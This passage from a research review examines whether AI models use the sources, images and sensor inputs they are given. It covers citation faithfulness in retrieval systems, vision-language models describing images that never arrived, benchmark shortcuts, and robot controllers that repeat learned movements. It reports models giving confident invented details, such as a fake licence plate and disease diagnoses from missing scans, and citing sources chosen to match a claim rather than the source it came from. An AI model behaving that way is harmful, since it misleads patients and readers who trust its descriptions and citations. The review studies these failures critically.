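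The control matters most in a third version, where the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the base model cites it 100% of the time without planting, because the test selects passages that the model has already cited. Planting lowers the rate to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, that rate would look like widespread unfaithfulness.

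Khan and Bhuyan compared the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had built from it by reinforcement learning. That training rewarded the agents for final answers that matched a reference, and it also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. The table shows how often the planted words moved the citation in the main version.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
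|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results on Wikipedia-based questions as about one in seven citations being unfaithful. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia datasets is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The 14.0% on Natural Questions is far below the 57% for Command R+ on a version of the same dataset. The control can't explain the difference, because its rate on Natural Questions is zero. The two tests differ in the model, the choice of phrase and the scoring. Khan and Bhuyan count every usable answer, whether or not it repeats the phrase.

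Training on answer correctness didn't improve the citations. None of the agents had a significantly lower rate than the base model on any dataset, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of seven percentage points or more. R-Search's rate was higher than the base model's on all four datasets, and the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

The comparison has three important limits. The agents learned to run their own searches over several turns, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the questions it did answer may not be typical. The comparison also lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, which would have isolated the effect of the rewards.

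It's also debatable whether a moved citation is unfaithful. The models had instructions to use only the passages, and the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following the instructions, but they didn't check by hand how often that reading fits. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have learned Ledger's name from the article and then chosen the citation by matching words. The test does show that a citation can change while the answer and its real source stay the same.

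### How one model decides to cite

The internal evidence also suggests that models cite partly by matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss examined Llama 3.1 8B as it answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model received each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They prompted the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

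After the word "Kampala", the model can open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured the difference between the scores of these two tokens. They then used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into the other, to see which parts of the network affected this difference. On their scale, 0 means the copied state left the unrelated run unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

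They found many components that work together:

- In the first layer, a feed-forward network adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document. Later layers pass this on to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but changing the state at that word could restore or break the citation, so the state seems to record that the name also occurs in the document.
- Attention heads and feed-forward networks in layers 10 to 20 build on this signal. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold before the model cites.
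- Later components, including a head in layer 24, raise the score of the opening bracket relative to the full stop.

Strengthening or weakening these components changed how often the model cited. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the outputs of a stricter selection of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On a harder dataset with several documents per question, a factor of 1.3 raised the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to only 124 out of 6,808.

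The state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on citing. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model decides whether to cite mainly by matching names, in a shallow process that runs alongside answering. The experiment only partly supports this. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The relevant and unrelated documents also differed in the name as well as the fact. Testing a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would show whether the model checks more than the name.

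### Whether this harms a reader who checks

On one view, it doesn't matter whether a cited source produced the claim. A reader who opens the cited page and finds the claim there has evidence for it, wherever the model got it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that support a claim from sources that led the model to make it in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They point out that the supporting sources would be just as valid if another model had written the same claim. Similarly, a doctor does nothing wrong by remembering a dose and then finding a reference for it.

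Checking the cited page also catches many errors that come from a model's outdated memory. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked search-equipped models about facts that had changed after their training. The cited page contradicted the model's answer in 6 of 694 cases when the answer was current, and in 27 of 33 when it was outdated.

A citation chosen to fit the claim can mislead even a careful reader. On 8 August 2026, a model in the same study confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results, and it cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site. A reader who found Chriss's name in that article would be wrongly reassured. If a model settles on an answer and then looks for a source that matches it, the reader doesn't see the pages that disagree.

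Some evidence suggests that models favour sources that agree with the text they are supporting. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, asked to supply citations for scientific texts, chose contrasting work about 10% of the time, even with live web search. The human authors had cited contrasting work in 33% of the same places, though the researchers had selected the sample to give that proportion. A reader who checked only GPT-5.1's citations would rarely find an opposing view, but this doesn't show that the model was working from memory.

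Few readers check every citation. Someone who opens three of twenty and finds all three claims supported may conclude that the model works from its sources and trust the other seventeen. If the model wrote the answer from memory, the three checks show only that it remembered those points correctly. Wallat and colleagues note that in law and medicine, even judging whether a document supports a claim can take expert knowledge.

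Whether the cited source produced a claim matters little if the reader checks that claim against a reliable, current source. It matters more for claims the reader doesn't check, and for whoever has to correct the system after an error. If an outdated name came from an old article, better search results might fix the error, but if it came from training, the model could repeat it even when given the right article.

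## Whether models use the images they are asked about

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant to look at a photograph of a mole, but the upload fails. The assistant runs on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It should reply that no photograph arrived. If it describes the mole instead, the description can't be based on an image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, floor plans and licence plates. They sent the questions without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, and on average the models produced them for more than 60% of the questions.

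The invented details can be precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas licence plate BYR 3342 and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

A common instruction meant to tie models' answers to the image made mirages more frequent. When the prompt included "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the developer interfaces did, but starting the message with "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. The false line partly excuses the error, but software could easily produce the same line when an upload fails.

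Asadi and colleagues also used that line to ask Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Later work found similar rates and some ways to reduce them. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. They used a separate image encoder to check whether the image matched the question, and withheld the answer if it didn't. Combined with other signals, this check lowered the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models to decline instead, which lowered rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The training eliminated mirages on blank images,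 and the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

### Scoring well without the images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images, and calculated

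mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests and was highest for medical ones.

Lucky guesses explain part of this. The version of VQA-RAD in the paper, a radiology test, has only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%. But guessing doesn't explain all of it. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing.

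Images still made a large difference to some scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and test, but their own results include exceptions such as this one.

The most extreme result came from a small text-only model. A version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters was trained on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it ranked above all the large vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. The large models had no such training on this test, so the result shows how much the text reveals about the answers, but not whether those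 models used that information.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests in the comparison when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without warning. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a warned model reasons cautiously from the text, while an unwarned one behaves as if it had an image and also picks up hidden patterns. This explanation is a guess based on one model's scores, and changing the prompt can affect accuracy for other reasons. The drop matters to test designers because they often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess, and this method will miss some of them.

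### Removing questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for repairing an existing test:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole test without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the test's training questions and the removed ones, then remove any other questions it gets right.
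4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

They applied it, without the optional step, to three models and three tests. The arrows show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
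| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each test, but it would remove many even from a test whose questions all required the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The share removed was well above that, so the wording or general knowledge must help the models, though by less than the raw counts suggest.

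The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Questions that a model can answer without an image are probably easier in other ways, so cleaning leaves a harder test. A model whose answers never changed when the image was removed would score zero on the remaining questions, which may be why GPT-5.1 did worse than chance on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed little. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two tests, by margins of about five and ten questions, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

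### Taking away parts of the image

A model that makes up the contents of a missing image may still use an image it is given. It is hard to tell from a single answer whether it did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image and labels some answers "mirage-like", but treats the label only as a proxy for whether the model used the image. Removing or changing part of the image gives more information about this.

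In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested models on POPE, a widely used set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, after randomly deleting some of the image tokens, the vectors the encoder passes to the language model. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B by only about 3 percentage points. Two larger models were slightly more accurate with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them.

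The remaining tokens can describe areas whose own tokens are gone, because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture. When Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of the picture itself, before encoding it, accuracy on POPE fell from between 94% and 98% to between 76% and 81%. With no picture at all, it was 50% to 57%, about what guessing would give. The models were clearly using the pictures, but they didn't need all the detail.

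The models also depended less on the object itself than one might expect. Lan and colleagues took pictures that contained the object and blacked out exactly its pixels. The rate at which Qwen3-VL 8B reported the object as present fell only from 99% to 94%, while Molmo 7B's rate fell from 94% to 67%. But a black patch keeps the object's outline, so a model might still recognise a cat from its silhouette. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered the rates further, to between 44% and 84% for the seven models.

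Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a better test, because no outline gives the object away and the right answer is always no. The models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. They seem to infer objects from their surroundings, such as a glove from a baseball field.

Accuracy captures only part of the effect of these changes. Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred "yes" to "no". Removing the object weakened this preference even in many cases where the answer stayed the same.

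They then added "unknown" as a possible answer. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it. Qwen3-VL 32B chose it 81% of the time when the image was mostly noise but never when the image was missing, which suggests that some models can recognise a bad image better than a missing one.

### Changing the question and keeping the image

Another way to test whether models rely on text is to ask different questions about the same image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) took 540 images that already had questions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new ones for each. Three were based on the original question or on a series of simpler sub-questions. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so that its wording would give away as little as possible.

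All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues report that open models scored 10% to 16% on these questions and proprietary models 27% to 38%, but their results list the open model Qwen3.5 9B at 42.0%, the highest score.

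The paper attributes the drops in scores on the new questions to models relying on the text, but its own control makes this doubtful. Without images, six small open models scored 1% to 9% on every kind of question. On the original questions, they scored 5% to 9% without images and 40% to 69% with them, so few of the answers could be worked out from the text alone. The new questions are probably just harder. Claude rated the ones written from the image alone 4.07 out of 5 for difficulty, against 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied with them.

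The models Singla and colleagues tested without images scored low, whereas large models in *Mirage* kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The results differ partly because Singla and colleagues asked for free-form answers instead of offering a list of options. Model size may also explain some of the difference, since they didn't run this control on the proprietary models.

### When the image says blue and the model says yellow

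In many of these tests, the model's expectations about the world help it answer correctly. Images that contradict those expectations test what happens when they don't help. If a model is shown a blue banana and calls it yellow, the encoder may have failed to encode the blue, or the information may have reached the language model and been overridden by its learned prior that bananas are yellow.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue for the second explanation. They showed 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour to ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to compare the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at every layer, and found the layer where the score for the visual answer overtook the score for the remembered one and stayed ahead.

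This crossover came 36% of the way through the network in DeepSeek-Janus and 71% in Qwen2-VL 7B. An early crossover didn't make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision, with a crossover at 60%, favoured the visual answer at the last layer in 96% of cases, while InternVL2 8B, with one at 66%, did so in only 58%. Larger versions of the weaker models favoured the visual answer more often. InternVL2 26B did so in 87% of cases, and the rate rose from 75% in the smallest Qwen2-VL to 96% in the largest.

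To find out whether the failures began with perception, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues showed each model the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between its internal states for the two images before the crossover. If the model failed because it barely registered the blue, the two states should be closer together when it followed its prior than when it followed the image. But the distances were similar, with the average when the model followed the image 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when it followed its prior. They also trained a simple classifier to read the colour from the model's states. The classifier worked well from a tenth of the way through every network, and was almost equally confident whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow".

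The comparison depends on sorting the cases correctly into successes and failures, and that sorting is uncertain. InternVL2's final scores favoured the visual answer in 58% of cases, but its accuracy was 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures. The model may therefore have answered correctly in some of the cases counted as failures.

Across seven models, the gap between the two final scores predicted how often a model followed the image, with a rank correlation of 0.847, while the strength of the encoding did not. A strong correlation was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted a model as following the image when the visual answer had the higher final score.

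### What the patching shows

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing the states at one layer of the blue-banana run with those from the yellow-banana run. In nine models, this changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Patching only the last position, as researchers commonly do with text models, changed at most 1%. Patching only the text positions changed at most 2%, so nearly all the effect came from the image positions.

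This shows where the colour information is and that the model's answer depends on it, but not why a model would call a blue banana yellow. The inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that answers "yellow" after the patch may be correctly reporting the colour in that picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that no answer changed in the opposite direction, from the usual colour to the one in the original picture. But the inserted states contained only usual colours, so no such change could have been expected.

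They also tried to correct the failures in three of the smaller models by steering the models' internal states in the average direction from ordinary to recoloured pictures. A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into many separate features, to strengthen 50 visual features and weaken 50 associated with the prior. The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, for InternVL2, where steering corrected 14 of 293 answers and made three correct answers wrong.

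The intervention worked best in early layers. At InternVL2's crossover layer, it gained 0.3 points or less. The crossover seems to show the result of processes that begin earlier.

### The heads that carry the image's answer

Information from the image most likely reaches the answer through attention heads. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, searched for the heads involved using pictures of implausible scenes. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the prompt "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B answered "moon" without the picture but preferred "sun" with it. Across more than 400 such pictures, each model favoured the usual answer only about a quarter of the time when shown the picture.

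The researchers selected the 20 heads in each model that most favoured the visual answer and the 20 that most favoured the usual answer. Both groups were mostly in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the visual heads directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head. Weakening the visual heads' attention to the image and strengthening the other group's attention to the text raised the share of usual answers from 27% to 74%. Doing the opposite lowered the share to 16%.

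Ortu and colleagues conclude that the visual heads specifically handle conflicts between the image and the model's prior, because suppressing the heads' attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged. POPE is a weak test of this, since accuracy on it barely falls even when most of the image tokens are removed. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, instead measured the visual answer's lead in score over the other answer. Removing heads of this kind reduced that lead by a similar amount whether or not the image conflicted with the prior. The heads therefore seem to be part of how models ordinarily read images.

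That route is easier to block than to strengthen. Vankadaru and DuTell tested eleven open models. In most of them, removing the top 20 attention heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Tripling the heads' deviation from their average output corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the model's prior expectations, but this worked much less reliably on a second set of pictures.

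Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, describe the opposite failure, in which models rely on the image when they should rely on prior knowledge. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Accuracy fell from above 90% with ordinary pictures to between 17.7% and 55.7%, as models reported the colour in the picture instead of answering red. Removing 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers that had correctly relied on prior knowledge, but at most 7.5% of the answers to questions about the colour in the picture.

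The researchers conclude that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it. But they found these heads by comparing two prompts, so the heads may partly reflect how a model distinguishes "here" from "usually". When the researchers instead selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the prompt, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the visually based answers. This result weakens the contrast between following the image and overriding it, but doesn't reverse it. Following the image by default is also consistent with the blue banana experiment, where most models favoured the visual answer in most cases.

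### Correcting the prior with examples

If a model has registered an unusual detail but its prior overrides it, it should be possible to correct the answer without improving the model's vision. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by putting solved examples in the prompt. For example, a model that sees a peacock with three legs may say that it has two. Before asking about the peacock, they showed the model other animals, such as a dog with five legs, with the correct counts.

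The tasks covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and its position relative to another. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that contradicted the prior and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on contradictory pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture. Four other model families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points across both kinds combined.

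Besides drawing attention to the picture, the examples may have given the model evidence that altered animals were common in this test, because Wang and colleagues balanced ordinary and altered pictures among them where possible. It would be reasonable to trust an odd count more after seeing such examples, which may explain why the largest model's accuracy at counting the legs of ordinary animals fell by 6.3 points.

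A second experiment avoids this problem because it adds no examples. Wang and colleagues identified the image tokens that mainly conveyed what the object was, such as "peacock", and prevented the model from attending to them while it answered. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. In both large models they tested, blocking these tokens improved accuracy on all five tasks and helped more than blocking the same number of random tokens. Blocking tokens only removes information, so the models must already have had the information they needed to do better.

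### Failing to see and failing to use

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) argues that errors in vision-language models come from a missing step between perceived evidence and the decision, rather than from poor perception, which it describes as the dominant explanation. The masking experiment is the clearest support for this view. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) adds behavioural evidence from five models, which answered questions about the relevant visual details before giving a final answer. Even when they got all the details right, their final answers were less accurate if the prior was very strong. Rewording the text to weaken the prior could change the final answer without changing the answers about the details.

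Training can also improve results without changing the image encoder. Singla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct answers and left its encoder untouched. On questions from unfamiliar sources, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. The encoder supplied the same information, so the gain must have come from how the language model used it.

Other errors begin with perception. Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, so expectations about animals could not interfere, and giving the models examples did not consistently improve their counts. Lan and colleagues found that tokens from different parts of a picture became increasingly alike in the later layers of an image encoder, which could make it hard to tell exactly where something is. They didn't test whether this caused particular errors.

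Much of the evidence for arbitration comes from colour, which is easy to perceive. Recolouring a banana changes every image patch it covers, while a hairline fracture might change only one or two. So even if a classifier can detect "blue" in a model's states, that is little evidence that the encoding would preserve a fracture.

Image quality and the prior can also affect the same answer. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred pictures or added noise, and fitted the results with

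log-odds(the image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c,

where τ is the clarity of the picture, π is the strength of the prior when the model has no picture, and *c* is a constant. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, *a* was 0.31. Reducing the clarity to a tenth would therefore lower the log-odds by about 0.7, enough to reduce a 73% chance of following the image to about 57%. Both clarity and the prior had a measurable effect in ten of the eleven models, and a blurrier picture lost influence whether the prior was weak or strong.

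When Vankadaru and DuTell restored only the contradictory object in a heavily blurred picture, models followed the image 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Sharpening the object in a clear picture didn't help, and cropping the picture to the object usually made things worse. So poor perception explains some of the errors on degraded pictures, but it doesn't seem to explain why models override clear ones.

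A limited test suggests that newer commercial models also depend on the object. On the same kind of implausible scene, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon still gave the answer that matched the image in 83% to 91% of cases when they received only the part of the picture containing the object. They did so in 30% to 51% of cases when they received a random part of the same size. Blur and noise also made all three less likely to follow the image.

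Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a deployed system could first ask each question without the image, to measure the prior and flag cases where the model is likely to override what it sees. These warnings would be unreliable, because clarity and the prior together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases in the open models. When one answer in a pair followed the image and the other didn't, predictions based on clarity and the prior were correct about which was which only 60% to 71% of the time.

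## Whether robot controllers use their cameras, body sensors and instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. Like a vision-language model, it takes images and text as input, but it produces movements, which are harder to compare with the input than sentences are. A robot that puts a can of soup in a basket may have located the can and followed the instruction, or it may have repeated a movement from its training that happened to end at the can.

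### From camera images to movement

CogACT2, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from Microsoft Research Asia, has a deliberately simple design. As Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *CogACT2*, it works in a loop:

1. The robot supplies four images: the current view from its main camera, the current view from a camera on each wrist, and the main camera's view from one second earlier.
2. A vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into vectors.
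3. A second network receives these vectors together with the robot's state, which gives the position and rotation of each hand and how far each gripper is open.
4. This network starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk of 30 movements. For each arm, a movement consists of three numbers for position, six for rotation and one for the gripper.
5. The robot carries out the movements, and the loop starts again with new images.

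The state comes from proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own posture. Sensors measure the joint angles, and software calculates the hand's position from those angles. Some models receive the joint angles, but CogACT2 receives only the hand's pose (its position and rotation), because joints differ from robot to robot.

The movements in a chunk cannot depend on anything the cameras record after the chunk begins. In *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot makes 20 movements a second. A model called π0.5 gets new images every quarter of a second, while X-VLA gets them every second and a half, after 30 movements.

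### How a robot can succeed by repeating a movement

Most of these models learn by imitation. People operate a robot by remote control, and training adjusts the network until it moves the robot the way they did. The training rewards a match regardless of which input the network used to produce it.

LIBERO, a widely used simulated test, has 40 tasks for a single robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 demonstrations of each. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that each task's demonstrations have almost the same layout. If the soup is always in one place, a network that learns to move to that place matches the demonstrations as well as one that learns to find the soup. The standard test keeps the familiar layouts, so it doesn't distinguish between the two networks.

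De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a related problem, "causal confusion", in 2019. Their example is a network that learns to drive by imitating a person who brakes for pedestrians. If the network can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, it can predict the braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian. It then fails when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would have learned to drive better. In LIBERO, the misleading cue is a coincidence of the layout, not an effect of the action, but it also predicts the demonstrated movement without being the reason for it.

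The same thing happens on real robots. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. It did both almost perfectly, but it failed when asked to rotate the banana, a new combination of a motion and an object it had trained on.

### Seven kinds of disturbance

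In October 2025, Fei, Wang and colleagues published *LIBERO-Plus*, which keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. They tested ten models, some of them variants of one another. The table shows success rates for four of them.

| Model | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | New background |
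|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 4.0% | 41.1% | 67.0% | 50.5% |

Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to factors such as the camera and the starting pose. Seven of the ten models fell below 30% under at least one of these two changes, but only three of those seven had started at about 95%. The other three, including OpenVLA-OFT, stayed above 30% under both.

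The models needed their cameras. When the researchers replaced all the images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. But a black frame is unlike anything in the training data, so the collapse doesn't show what a model normally takes from the image. Moving the objects is a better test. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved, which suggests that they had partly learned to reach for a particular location instead of finding the object.

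Fei and colleagues also conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but this is too strong. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, which wouldn't happen if the models ignored it. The words affected the robot's movements but didn't reliably determine which object it picked up. When the researchers changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on a group of tasks about picking out objects, though the blank instruction made it do much worse on longer tasks.

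### Moved objects and new tasks

The 2025 scores are out of date for most of these disturbances. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) lists LIBERO-Plus averages of 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues reported averages of 84.4% for π0.5 and 94.6% for CogACT2. CogACT2 scored 91.1% with a moved camera and 93.0% with a new starting pose. They had fine-tuned it only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, after pretraining it on a much larger and more varied collection.

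Progress has been slower on LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark from 2025. Replaying a movement fails in two of its tests, because one swaps the positions of objects and the other asks for a different task in a familiar scene. The table compares π0.5 and CogACT2 with two models that were trained differently. Singh and Kanjilal, of the company Ragento, trained RageVLA on demonstrations that software had rearranged so that objects could be almost anywhere. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, without demonstrations, by rewarding it whenever it completed a task in simulation.

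| Model | Undisturbed | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| RageVLA | 96% | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after robot training | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The last two models do much better on the changed tests, probably because a fixed movement would have earned them little in training or, in Qwen's case, because it reasons in words before every movement. That reasoning takes about four seconds per movement even on very fast hardware, and Qwen's undisturbed score fell to 21.9% with a shorter reasoning setting. Each research group tested its own model, so small differences between rows mean little.

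Older results for new tasks are far worse, which may be partly due to a flaw in the test. On the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, π0.5 succeeds at about 1% of new tasks. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. Unless testers correct for this, the robot receives the old instruction and is marked as failing when it follows it. Nobody has established which leaderboard entries this affected. In an independent test that Singh and Kanjilal cite, π0.5 scored 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one, close to the 25.3% in the table. Tang and colleagues use the leaderboard figure to argue that π0.5 tends to repeat the trained task, so they probably overstate how often it does.

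π0.5 doesn't simply replay movements either. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by increasing distances in ten LIBERO tasks. π0.5 succeeded in every attempt with the object in its usual place, in about 60% when the object was 14 cm away, and in 7% to 11% at 28 cm. The gripper opens to only about 8 cm, so a fixed movement would have missed the object at 14 cm. The model must have used the images to correct its path, but only within a limited range of the familiar position.

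### The same scene with different instructions

A clean way to test whether a robot uses its instruction is to change only the instruction. Liang and colleagues designed the RoboTwin-Instr test to do this. Within each group of episodes, the first images are identical pixel for pixel and the robot starts in the same state, so a robot that ignored the instruction would behave the same way whatever it was told, apart from random variation.

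This limits the score of a robot that ignores its instructions. When the instruction is either to press a stapler or to lift it, such a robot can score at most 50%, and CogACT2 scored 100%. CogACT2 also beat the 50% limit when the instruction specified which arm to use (72.5%) or described the target by a feature such as colour or size (63.1%). When the instruction is to place an object to the left of, to the right of or on top of another, the limit is 33%, and CogACT2 scored 38.3%. For stacking three coloured blocks in one of six orders, the limit is 17%, and it scored 10.8%. This low score may partly reflect the difficulty of stacking blocks, so it doesn't prove that the model ignored the order.

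### Corrupting one sensor

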